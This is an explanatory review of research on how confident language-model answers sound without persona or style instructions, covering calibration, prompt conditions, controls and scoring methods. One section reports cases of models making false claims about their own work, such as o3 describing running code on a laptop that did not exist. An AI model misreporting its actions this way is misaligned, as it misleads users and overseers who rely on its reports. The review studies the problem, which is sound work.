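# How confident language models sound when given no persona or style instructions

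## What it means for an answer to sound too sure

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The wording of their answers conveys some degree of certainty, even when nobody has asked how certain an answer is.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "What is the capital of Mauritania?" A model might answer "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott," "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott," or simply "It's Nouakchott." All three name the right city, but they would give a reader different ideas of how safe the answer is to repeat.

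Hedges are words that signal doubt, like "maybe" and "I'm not sure", and boosters are words that signal certainty (Zhou and colleagues call them "strengtheners"). The word lists in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) include "might", "perhaps" and "probably" as hedges, and "clearly", "definitely" and "undoubtedly" as boosters. An answer with neither, such as "It's Nouakchott", is a plain statement.

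Readers hear confidence in a plain statement, even when it contains no words that stress certainty. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people rated messages for apparent confidence from 0 to 100. Messages without a hedge scored about 86, and messages with a hedge scored about 36. Zhou and colleagues also found that people were about as willing to rely on a plain statement as on one with a booster, such as "definitely". A model can therefore sound far too sure without using any boosters, and counting them will miss most overconfidence.

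Researchers disagree about how to rate the confidence of a plain statement. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) puts it in a middle category called "qualified", together with answers that contain "likely" or "generally", and keeps the top category for words like "definitely". The scoring instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) place a short, decisive answer without hedges near 100 out of 100. The readers' ratings fit the second scale better.

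### Wording, internal confidence and correctness

Expressed confidence is how certain the wording of an answer sounds to a reader. Readers can take the same hedge to mean different probabilities. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to read answers worded with varying certainty and give a lower and an upper bound for how likely the AI seemed to consider its answer correct. For the English answers, the bounds averaged about 39% and 61%. Japanese speakers judged the most certain phrases in their language to be less certain than speakers of the other six languages judged theirs. These figures are rough because each language had only seven to ten participants, but they are a good reason to distrust any table that gives "probably" one exact percentage.

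Internal confidence is how strongly the model favours its answer. Researchers estimate it in one of two ways. They can read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, or they can put the same question to the model many times and see how often the answer changes. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, did the second. They drew 20 further answers to each question and counted how many contradicted the original one. If half of the 20 named some other city, the model's internal confidence in Nouakchott would be 50%. ("Honolulu" and "Hawaii" as birthplaces of Barack Obama don't contradict each other, so that pair would not lower the score.)

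None of this requires the model to feel sure or unsure. Internal confidence is an imperfect measurement of what a program does, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, warn against treating a model's probabilities as its true uncertainty. Nearly all chatbot users are also unable to see this measurement. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, point out that wording is the main sign of certainty available to users.

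The confidence a model expresses can be completely unrelated to its internal uncertainty. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes tests on several small language models, including GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2 XL found text about invented history much harder to predict than text about real history, so its predictions reflected that the material was unfamiliar. Yet its answers about unfamiliar matters contained no more phrases like "not sure" or "perhaps". Difficulty in predicting a text is only a rough measure of doubt about an answer, but this kind of mismatch between internal uncertainty and wording is relevant to whether an answer sounds too sure.

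Models use hedges with some consistency, but only coarsely. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, told 13 models to hedge when uncertain and calculated the average internal confidence behind each phrase, counting the absence of a hedge as its own phrase. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ranking of phrases by confidence was similar across sets of questions, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Without the "no hedge" category, the correlation fell to 0.39, and it fell for most of the other models too. For these models, whether an answer contains a hedge is therefore a better guide to internal confidence than which hedge it contains.

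Whether an answer is correct does not depend on how confidently the model words it or how often the model would give it again. Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania even if a model says so hesitantly and would usually name another city if asked again.

### Two ways for confidence to be wrong

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers it presents as 70% likely should be right. Researchers have to measure this over many answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. A model is faithful if the confidence it expresses matches its internal confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. Researchers can check faithfulness one answer at a time.

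An answer can be faithful, meaning that its wording matches the model's internal confidence, and still be wrong. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) imagine a model whose training text came from conspiracy channels and which has absorbed a falsehood so thoroughly that it repeats it every time it is asked. If the model states the falsehood flatly, the answer is faithful because the model is internally confident in it. They call such errors "honest mistakes", and a model that makes many of them is badly calibrated.

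Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right and attaches "I'd put this at 60%" to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated. But suppose also that, when asked repeatedly, it always gives the same answer to half of the questions and keeps changing its answer to the rest. Then the wording sounds too unsure for the first half and too sure for the second, and it doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check.

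Researchers disagree about which fault matters more. Yona, Aharoni and Geva favor faithfulness because a model's internal confidence is in principle always available to it, whereas calibration requires the model to distinguish its true answers from its false ones. Models are worst at that on the questions where a warning would help most. But a person who acts on a false answer is no better off because its wording matched the model's confidence. Studies of overconfidence should therefore specify which standard they use, especially since papers use the terms differently. Ghafouri and colleagues use "epistemic calibration" for the match between internal certainty and wording, which is closer to faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues reserve "calibration" for comparisons with correctness, as this report does from here on.

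A model can also sound too unsure in both of these ways. If it hedges an answer it would give every time, people may doubt accurate information, as Ghafouri and colleagues note.

### Claims about the model's own work

Besides claims about the world, models make competence claims, which are about their own ability, knowledge or completed work. For example, "I ran the code and the total is 4,182" contains both a claim about the sum and a competence claim that the model ran the code.

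A model's claim about what it did or can do may be false even if its answer is right. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites a finding that o3, an OpenAI model, sometimes described running code on its own MacBook Pro, a laptop that did not exist. It also mentions a Claude model that was operating a vending machine business and promised a customer delivery "in person". Both statements are misleading without boosters, so a list of hedges and boosters would classify them as plain statements. An encyclopedia would not settle them either. The only way to check a competence claim is to compare it with what the model did or could do.

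### Prompts, personas and training

A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. In a chatbot, it contains the user's question and usually a lot of text the user never sees. A system prompt is a set of instructions, typically written by the company that runs the service, that comes before the conversation. According to *System prompts*, a page by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, every conversation in Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps starts with one. Anthropic uses it partly to encourage Claude to discuss topics factually and objectively. Anthropic's updates to that prompt don't apply to the API, which outside developers use to send requests to Claude. Two people can therefore ask the same model the same question and get answers written under different instructions, even if neither mentioned tone.

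A persona instruction tells the model what sort of character to be. For example, a system prompt in Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* describes a friendly chatbot who always responds in the style of a pirate. When asked how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the model calls the user "Matey" and answers "None at all." The persona changed the vocabulary, and it could easily have changed how emphatic the answer was as well. A study of a model's ordinary tone therefore has to leave such instructions out.

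The same guide explains how a model keeps track of who is speaking. A chat model just continues a single sequence of text. A chat template combines separate messages into that sequence, with markers to show where the system prompt, the user's turn and the model's turn begin. The markers differ between models, even between two built on the same base model, and using the wrong ones can make the answers drastically worse. A researcher who gets the template wrong may mistake the resulting malfunction for the model's tone.

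Those foundations come from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next stretch of text in a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. The resulting base model continues any document it receives, in whatever voice the document suggests. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, partly using human preferences, so that the responses they want, such as helpful and accurate ones, become more likely.

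Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly refines one character, "the Assistant", out of the many that a base model can imitate. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is even roughly right, a model without a persona instruction still has the persona its developers trained into it. *Assistant axis*, also from Anthropic, compares many personas in three models and places the trained Assistant near roles such as evaluator, consultant and analyst, with ghosts and hermits at the far end. Consultants may tend to sound confident, but the Assistant's similarity to them does not prove that the default is overconfident.

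### Why asking the model doesn't settle it

Many studies measure a model's confidence by asking the model to state it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) includes a prompt that asks the model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0% to 100%. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a separate request after the answer, asking for only a whole number between 0 and 100. Confidence that a model states because the prompt asked for it is called elicited confidence. Unprompted confidence is the confidence that the wording conveys when the prompt did not ask about certainty. It is the only kind most users see, since they rarely ask a model to rate its answer. Sadi and colleagues make the same point in explaining why they scored only the hedging that models produced unprompted.

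There are several reasons to doubt that the confidence a model reports when asked is a useful guide to how confident it sounds when not asked.

Asking models to express certainty changes their wording a lot. Zhou and colleagues gave exam questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When the models were given only the question, 5% of their answers contained any marker of certainty or doubt, compared with about 65% when they were also told to express certainty. The questions were multiple-choice, where a single letter is a natural reply, so the 5% may understate how often those models hedged in conversation.

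Asking a model to express uncertainty can also change its answer. In one example from Yona, Aharoni and Geva, a model asked who wrote the screenplay for *The Dress* named Harold Pinter without hedging. When the prompt included demonstrations of hedging, the model answered that it was "probably" Alex van Warmerdam. A researcher who saw only the second answer would not know that an ordinary user gets a different name, stated without any sign of doubt.

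How a model is asked for its confidence also matters. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that confidence expressed in words was better calibrated than confidence expressed in numbers, and that the models' own probabilities were better calibrated than either. Two teams could test the same model and report different amounts of overconfidence because one asked for a phrase and the other for a percentage.

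The confidence figure a model reports is also a poor guide to its internal confidence. Zhang and colleagues asked 30 models to rate their answers from 0 to 10. Across individual answers on classification tasks, the average correlation between these ratings and the models' internal confidence was 0.135, where 0 means no relationship. Adding remarks such as praise or criticism to the prompt could raise the ratings without making them track internal confidence any better.

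The question for this report is whether a model's wording tends to convey too much confidence when nobody has given it a persona, asked for a style or mentioned certainty. The answer may differ between a trivia question and a report on finished work, and between a model from 2023 and one from 2026. It may also depend on whether the wording is compared with the answer's correctness or with the model's own internal confidence.

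## What counts as the default, and what to compare it with

In the default condition, the model gets no instruction about persona, style or certainty. To learn much from it, a researcher also needs control conditions that each differ from it in one known way. For example, if a model's answers score 0.80 on a scale of expressed confidence, a researcher with no comparison can't tell whether the score reflects the model's general tendency, the choice of questions or a stray word in the prompt.

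### What "no instructions" can mean

Researchers usually send questions through an API, where they can leave the system prompt empty, but many use a generic one such as "You are a helpful assistant." Most users use products like ChatGPT, which have their own system prompts.

An empty prompt and a generic one probably give similar results. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the activations in each layer of a model (the numbers it computes while processing text) with and without a system prompt. Across 14 models, minimal prompts noticeably changed about 5% of the layers, while personas such as a Shakespearean actor changed about 50%. But a small internal change can accompany a change in behavior. Safety instructions changed only about 7% of the layers, yet *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) found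 that all 13 models it tested refused more readily under prompts that prioritized refusing unsafe requests than under prompts that prioritized direct answers. Testing both the empty and the generic prompt is therefore worthwhile.

The difference between an API and a product can be much larger. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) submitted 50 patients' questions to two OpenAI models, three times each, through the API with an empty system prompt and through ChatGPT. They counted the answers in which the model limited its own role with "I can't" or "I cannot". GPT-5.4 did this in 42.0% of the API answers and 24.7% of the ChatGPT answers, so a researcher who used only the API would overestimate how often ChatGPT users see such disclaimers. For GPT-5.3 the shares were 10.0% and 6.0%, a gap that could easily be chance. The count also covers only two phrases, and other hedges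 may follow a different pattern.

One product can have several defaults. ChatGPT switches to a mode called ChatGPT Health when it detects a personal health question, so a user can get answers from a different setup without changing any settings.

Researchers also can't correct API results by a fixed amount, because the direction of the difference between the API and the chat interface varies. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that a Grok model gave a pseudo-scientific claim an average score of 75 through the API, but a score of 0 in 13 of 15 runs on the website. Gemini 3 Pro's score was higher on the website (35.7) than through the API (15.0). In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat interface. Neither comparison is about hedging, but tone probably doesn't carry over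 reliably either.

Copying a product's system prompt into the API did little to close the accuracy gap between API and product in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). With versions of the prompts that had circulated publicly, the average gap went from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points. Copying might work better for tone than for accuracy, but the copied text may be incomplete or out of date. Companies rarely publish these prompts, according to *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026). They also change them quickly. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents edits that xAI made to the prompt of its "Ask Grok" function within one week of July 2025, including lines about dry humor and vulgarity.

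The API with an empty system prompt is the cleanest default condition, because other researchers can reproduce it. A product is a different condition, since its system prompt may well contain style instructions, but most people read product output. A claim about "how ChatGPT sounds" should come from tests of ChatGPT and state when they were run.

### Settings that change hedging

Even a prompt without a persona can contain a seemingly harmless style instruction. Sadi and colleagues asked for answers that were accurate and concise. The baseline prompt in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) includes an instruction to answer briefly, in one sentence. This makes answers easier to score, but it probably also removes some hedges, because the model has to fit any caveat into the same sentence as the answer instead of adding it later.

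Some output formats leave no room for hedges. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had models sort patients by urgency and reply with a single letter, A, B or C. These replies measure the models' decisions but not how they would have worded their advice. The format of the question can have a similar effect without any instruction. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), API answers sometimes consisted only of the chosen option, while answers in the chat interface almost always included some explanation.

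Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of each word. At 0, the model always takes the most likely word. Researchers like this setting because it makes results easier to repeat, but it is not neutral. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that temperature changed both how well models told correct answers from incorrect ones and where they drew the line between the two. One reason is that a different temperature can produce a different answer, which may deserve a different degree of confidence.

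It is less clear how much temperature matters. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025), accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose, but the test used only questions that the models had already answered correctly, so some decline was likely. Wang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 0.7 on four models and saw no significant change in accuracy. Researchers also can't always set the temperature to 0. Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't let users set it at all, so *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) used the provider's default for that model. The default seems better for studying ordinary tone anyway, if researchers sample several answers to each question.

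Many current models can also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can often set how much. Sadi and colleagues switched this off or set it to the lowest level. Pu and colleagues used a high level for GPT-5.4 and none for GPT-5.3. GPT-5.4 produced far more "I can't" statements, but it was also newer and had web search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Reasoning could make a model sound more confident by settling a doubt, or less confident by turning up a complication that the model then mentions.

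### How the question is phrased

The phrasing of the question can matter more than any of these settings. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, tested this with 100 questions. Half were matters of opinion, like whether remote work is better than office work, and half had a known answer, like who wrote *Hamlet*. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each received every question in three forms, once with nothing added, once with an invitation to share "any caveats or nuances", and once with a demand for a straight answer with "No maybes, no qualifiers". All 900 requests used the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant answering questions."

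GPT-4o-mini then scored the hedging in each answer from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive). These were the averages:

| Added to the question | Opinion questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invitation to share caveats | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| Nothing | 1.59 | 0.07 |
| A demand for a straight answer | 0.43 | 0.00 |

On opinion questions, two short extra sentences reduced hedging by nearly three quarters, from 1.59 to 0.43. The experiment sampled each answer only once. All three models were small, and one of them also served as the judge. A human rater gave exactly the same score as the judge for only 67 of 100 answers, though 92 were within one point. These weaknesses can't easily explain such a large drop.

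The cause of the drop is less clear. The post attributes it to "imperativeness", meaning how commanding the prompt is, but concedes that the prompts also differ in content. The demand forbids qualifiers, while the invitation practically asks for them. The invitation is better seen as an instruction to be cautious, and the demand as an instruction to be confident.

The post describes Claude Haiku 4.5 as the most cautious model by default, with a "baseline" of 1.05, but that figure averages over all three phrasings. With nothing added, the three models scored nearly the same, with Claude at 0.89 and the other two at 0.80. Claude's lead in the average came mostly from its stronger response to the invitation to share caveats, where it scored 1.99.

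### Controls and what each isolates

**Paraphrased neutral prompts** show how much the output varies when a prompt's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) used them as a control in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*. They assigned seven models 162 personas from 12 categories, including occupation, religion, gender and political ideology, using sentences of the form "You are a {persona}". For comparison, they ran the models with no persona and with 30 versions of "a helpful assistant" (the original phrase and 29 paraphrases written by GPT-4).

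Results for the 30 paraphrases mostly stayed close to the results with no persona, while results for the 162 personas varied much more. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by almost 39 percentage points between the best and worst personas. Luz de Araujo and Roth measured accuracy, bias, attitudes and refusals, but not hedging. The closest measure was how often a model picked "unknown" in a multiple-choice test. Across personas, that share varied by 9 points for GPT-4 and 46 points for GPT-3.5, while the paraphrases again stayed near the baseline. It is therefore plausible that neutral prompts would also produce similar amounts of hedging, but this needs to be checked for each model.

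Paraphrases are useful for the other conditions too. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared answers written under a native-speaker persona with answers generated in the speaker's language. The persona answers contained more tentative language under all three wordings of the persona, so the finding does not depend on one particular wording.

**An explicitly cautious arm** (one of the conditions in an experiment) shows how unsure the model can sound when the prompt asks for caution. The exact wording of the request matters a lot. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* has a prompt that asks the model to hedge if it is uncertain but otherwise matches the plain prompt, including the one-sentence limit. The corresponding pair in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* is a slightly less clean comparison, because one prompt asks for a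 "brief" answer and the other for a "succinct" and "full" one.

A blanket instruction to hedge changes more than tone. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested a rule that told models to avoid definitive claims and use words like "may" and "might". Answers from a Llama model and a Qwen model became about 26% worse. If a study compares default answers with answers written under such a rule, readers may prefer the default answers just because they are better.

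Cautious instructions may also add hedges to correct answers. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated a model's ability to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones and its general willingness to refuse. Their system prompts changed the willingness much more, and more consistently, than the ability. If hedging works like refusing, a cautious prompt will mostly add hedges to right and wrong answers alike. The cautious arm shows the low end of the model's confidence range, and there is no reason to treat it as the ideal.

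**An explicitly confident arm**, such as the demand for a straight answer in the LessWrong experiment, marks the other end of the range. Such a prompt can change the claim as well as the wording. When asked this way whether eating meat is ethical, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that it is not, then added that leaving out the qualifiers had been misleading. Researchers should therefore check whether the model gives the same answer in every arm, and report separately on the questions where it does.

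A persona can change a model's stated confidence without a matching change in performance. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o take on the persona of an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. In each persona, a model estimated how many of ten science questions it could answer correctly, and answered the questions in response to a separate prompt. The estimates were higher for experts and lower for laypeople, but accuracy stayed about the same. In a sense the estimates suited the personas, because a real layperson would expect a low score on expert-level physics, but they were wrong about the answers the models actually gave.

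The models were asked to state their confidence, so this result doesn't establish that an expert persona makes answers sound surer when no one asks. It does suggest that a persona is a bad neutral control. Even a persona without expertise can affect stated confidence. Llama and Claude underestimated their scores for every gender, race and age group that Xu and colleagues assigned.

Labels such as "bold" and "cautious" don't guarantee the intended effect either. Abdullahi and colleagues tested five medical models on 1,466 emergency patients and 201 routine cases. They told each model that it was an emergency physician, specified a bold or cautious one in two further conditions, and measured how often the model recommended emergency care. The largest model, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, recommended it in 72% of cases as a cautious physician and 69% as a bold one. But MedGemma-27B recommended it slightly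 less often as a cautious physician (85%) than as a bold one (87%).

Part of the trouble may be that "cautious" is ambiguous in an emergency room, where it could mean sending more patients to emergency care to be safe or avoiding drastic recommendations. In any case, a study that uses cautious and confident arms has to check that they change expressed confidence in the intended direction. Abdullahi and colleagues also ran "no persona" and "helpful assistant" as separate controls, so they didn't have to assume the two are equivalent.

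**Comparing two versions of the same item** isolates the effect of a reason for doubt. Sadi and colleagues wrote 142 questions in a complete form and in a form that omitted the main thing the question was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The topic and the correct answer stay the same, so if a model's answers to both versions sound equally confident, the missing information hasn't affected its wording. Comparing easy questions with hard ones would show this less clearly, because the two sets would also differ in subject and length.

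Comparing a model with its **base model** helps isolate the effect of post-training, provided both receive comparable prompts. Zhang and colleagues had to show their base models two worked examples to get usable output, so the models they compared differed in their prompts as well as their training.

**Human answers to the same question** show how people with relevant knowledge would word a reply. A doctor replying to "I've had a cough for three weeks" may hedge more or less than the model. But the people and the model have to answer the same questions. Xu and colleagues compared models with people from a 2008 psychology study, but the original questions were unavailable, so they substituted others of varying difficulty. Any difference could therefore come partly from the questions. Pu and colleagues took their questions from a medical platform that also has physicians' replies, which would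 allow a closer comparison.

### Two estimates

With these controls, a researcher can calculate two simple numbers. One is the average expressed confidence in the default condition minus the average under the neutral paraphrases. The other is the position of the default between the two explicit arms:

position = (default − cautious) / (confident − cautious)

A position of 0 means the default sounds exactly as unsure as the cautious arm, and 1 means it sounds exactly as sure as the confident arm.

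Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the cautious arm scores 0.55, the neutral paraphrases 0.78, the default 0.80 and the confident arm 0.90. The difference between the default and the neutral paraphrases is 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02. The default's position between the cautious and confident arms is (0.80 − 0.55) / (0.90 − 0.55) = 0.25 / 0.35, or about 0.71.

Whether 0.02 matters depends on how much the paraphrases differ among themselves. If their scores run from 0.74 to 0.82, the default behaves like any other neutral prompt. If they all lie between 0.775 and 0.785, the default prompt probably does raise confidence a little. The difference would be zero if the model were equally overconfident under every neutral prompt, so this comparison can't rule out overconfidence.

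The position of 0.71 means that the default lies closer to the confident arm than to the cautious one. It doesn't show that the model is too confident, because the formula doesn't account for whether the answers are right or how strongly the model favors them. A default at 0.71 may well sound too cautious if 99% of the answers are correct, while even the cautious arm may sound too confident if half of them are wrong.

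The position also depends on how forceful the two explicit prompts are. Suppose a more insistent confident prompt raises the confident arm from 0.90 to 0.98. The default's position then falls from 0.71 to 0.58, although the default answers haven't changed. So positions can be compared between models, or between types of question, only if the cautious and confident prompts are the same. If the two arms barely differ, as with the bold and cautious physicians, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the result is meaningless.

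In the LessWrong averages, for example, if less hedging is treated as more confidence, the default has a position of about 0.41 for opinion questions and 0.91 for factual ones. The high figure for factual questions is appropriate, because a model should be close to its most confident wording when it answers a question like who wrote *Hamlet*.

### Why one answer per question isn't enough

Models hedge much more on some questions than on others, whatever the prompt. In a paired design, the researcher uses the same questions in every condition and compares the scores question by question. If the default answers were to trivia questions and the neutral answers were to medical questions, the difference between the conditions could be entirely due to the topics.

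Each question also needs several samples per condition. When Pu and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-5.4 the same question in the same way, two answers shared on average only 17–18% of their cited web pages. Wording may vary less than citations, but a single answer is still weak evidence of a model's habits. Pu and colleagues used three runs, and Wang and colleagues five.

Sampling more answers to each question doesn't replace asking more questions. Fifty questions with three answers each give 150 answers, but answers to the same question resemble one another, so treating all 150 as independent evidence would make the results look more certain than they are. Pu and colleagues averaged the three runs for each question, then compared the 50 averages.

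A mixed-effects model is a more general solution. This is a statistical model, not a language model, and in a simple version it treats each score as a sum:

score = baseline + effect of the condition + item effect + model effect + noise

The researcher wants to estimate the effect of the condition, such as the default minus the neutral controls. The item effect adjusts for each question separately, because some questions draw more hedges in every condition. The model effect does the same for each language model, because some are generally more cautious or more assertive. Statisticians treat the questions and models as samples from a larger population, so they call these two adjustments random effects.

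Sadi and colleagues used random effects for item and model in their main analysis. A question one standard deviation harder than average had roughly 16 times the odds of a wrong answer, so an analysis that ignored differences in difficulty could give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of changing the prompt.

The simple version assumes that the condition has the same effect everywhere, which is often false. Wang and colleagues let the difference between API and product vary by benchmark. A study of tone should likewise let the effect vary by language model, and should also report each model separately, because the average could show no effect if one model became more confident and another less. Most of these studies also cover only a handful of models, so their averages are weak evidence about models they didn't test.

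The position is a ratio of differences, so it needs one more step beyond this sum. A researcher can draw a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the position. After thousands of draws, the spread of the results shows how much the position depends on which questions were in the test. Wang and colleagues did this 10,000 times for their measure of consistency, using the same redrawn questions for the API and the product to keep the comparison paired.

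## Scoring how certain a text sounds

All of these calculations start from a score for how certain each answer sounds. Researchers get that score from word lists, trained classifiers, LLM judges (language models prompted to score another model's output) or human raters. The choice of method can determine a study's result, because different methods can rank the same models differently. They also score plain statements differently, and these make up most default answers to factual questions.

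### Word lists

The simplest tool is a program that searches an answer for known phrases and checks whether it contains a booster, a hedge or neither. Zhou and colleagues built their list by noting phrases in the models' answers that expressed certainty or doubt. They then wrote search patterns for these phrases and checked 100 random results by hand. After six rounds, the patterns were right more than 90% of the time, and the list contained 76 boosters and 105 hedges.

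A word list takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time and lets anyone see why an answer got its label. But it handles context badly. "Must" is a booster in "It must be Nouakchott" but gives an instruction in "You must renew your passport". The guide to academic hedging reproduced in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) includes "often", yet "Students often use smartphones" can be a confident claim about frequency. A simple count also gives "most likely" the same weight as "I'm really not sure, but maybe".

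The 90% figure applies to the text Zhou and colleagues used, which was mostly models' answers to exam questions after they had been asked to express certainty. Zhou and colleagues warn that the list may need to be adapted for other kinds of text. Models that haven't been asked about certainty may express doubt in less standard ways, such as "the records from this period are thin", which a list of stock phrases would miss.

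### Trained classifiers

A classifier can be trained on texts that people have already scored. Ghafouri and colleagues collected 800 texts, 160 from each of five sources: persuasive arguments by people and language models, reader comments on the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*, posts from a Reddit debating forum, texts about science, and explanations by the model Llama 3 8B of whether political claims were true. Fourteen people rated how assertive the texts were, from 0 for hesitant or non-committal language to 10 for decisive language. Individual raters' scores typically correlated at about 0.7 with the average score, though one rater's correlated at only 0.50.

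Ghafouri and colleagues then compared seven ways to predict the ratings. These included an older classifier built for news and scientific articles, a model that looked only at individual words, and GPT-4o with the raters' instructions as its prompt. GPT-4o did best after further training on the rated texts. Its mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings) was less than half that of the earlier methods.

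The test texts in that comparison came from the same five sources as the training texts. When Ghafouri and colleagues trained on four sources and tested on the fifth, the advantage shrank. The average error was 1.08 for the trained GPT-4o, 1.26 for GPT-4o with only a prompt and 1.71 for the older classifier. A Llama model with 11 billion parameters, which they added later, beat all three with 0.87. These errors are standardized, which usually means that always guessing the average rating would give an error of about 1. If that definition applies here, the trained GPT-4o was of little use on an unfamiliar kind of text, and a model meant to score chatbot answers should be trained on chatbot answers.

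The classifier's scores agreed fairly well with readers' ratings in a survey, but mainly when the texts differed widely in assertiveness. In the survey, 467 Americans rated GPT-4's explanations of political claims, including versions that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound more or less assertive. The correlation between scores and ratings was 0.59 across all versions, 0.40 among the original explanations, and 0.05 among the less assertive versions. Some decline is inevitable when the texts are more alike, but a study of default tone mostly has to compare similar texts, so 0.40 is the more relevant figure.

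Some individual scores look plainly wrong. One published example contains the phrase "undeniable truth" and calls the opposing view "reckless", yet it scored 0.42 out of 1, while another that explains at length why a figure is difficult to assess scored 0.68.

The study's main finding is that assertive wording is a poor guide to how certain the model is. Across GPT-4's explanations, the correlation between the two was only about 0.3. The real link may be stronger. The certainty score was a number GPT-4 gave when asked, rescaled to match how often it was right, so it measures elicited confidence, not internal confidence. An appendix also describes the score as the probability that the political claim is true. On that scale, 0.03 would mean the model is almost sure the claim is false, so a firm explanation would be appropriate. If the correlation used these scores directly, such firm rejections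 would count as overconfident.

The survey texts gave an even lower correlation of 0.05, partly because each explanation came in three tones that shared one certainty score. Among the original explanations alone, the correlation was 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. The link is probably weak, but these data don't establish its size.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three proficient speakers in each of five languages rate phrases from GPT-4o's answers on a seven-point scale, which they reduced to weak, moderate and strong certainty. They then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B to imitate each rater and took the majority vote of each language's three copies, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues averaged their raters' scores. On phrases outside the training set, the copies were right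 78% of the time on average, compared with about 84% for a human rater.

The human raters agreed only modestly. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.26 for Mandarin to 0.45 for English. Most disagreements were about whether a phrase was moderate or strong, which is a problem because a study of overconfidence depends on that distinction.

These classifiers also learned from unusual text. Rathi and colleagues showed the models examples with phrases like "I have no doubt that it is C" and discarded any answer that didn't follow the pattern. GPT-4o followed it in only 29% of its English answers. The answers they kept include no plain statements, and the classifiers have no category for them, so they can't score ordinary default output without more training.

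### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs a prompt instead of training data. Yona and colleagues define the decisiveness of an assertion as the probability a reader would assign to it being true, based only on the answer. They prompt the judge to list the assertions in an answer and score each one from 0 to 1. In one of the prompt's examples, an answer that begins with "I think" gets 0.8. In another, an answer that names two possible episodes of a television series gets 0.5 for each. Scoring assertions separately is useful for longer answers. A model might state flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician but hedge his birth year, and one score for the whole answer would hide the difference.

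Yona and colleagues checked the judge, Google's Gemini Ultra, by adding hedging phrases to 100 answers and having it score them. Its scores generally agreed with a survey of the probabilities that people attach to such phrases. But every answer contained a hedging phrase, so the check didn't test the judge on plain statements.

Tao and colleagues tried a simpler prompt, in which the judge scores the confidence expressed in a sentence from 0 to 100 based solely on its tone, without outside knowledge. They compared both prompts with human ratings of 1,622 sentences. With GPT-5 as the judge, the mean squared error was 183 for the tone prompt (a typical error of about 14 points) and 278 for the decisiveness prompt (about 17 points). With GPT-4o-mini, a weaker judge, the tone prompt's mean squared error was 352 (about 19 points).

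A small classifier that Tao and colleagues trained on human ratings did much better than any judge, with an error of 51, or about 7 points. It also ran in seconds at almost no cost. But it had an advantage because its training ratings had gone through the same filter as the test ratings.

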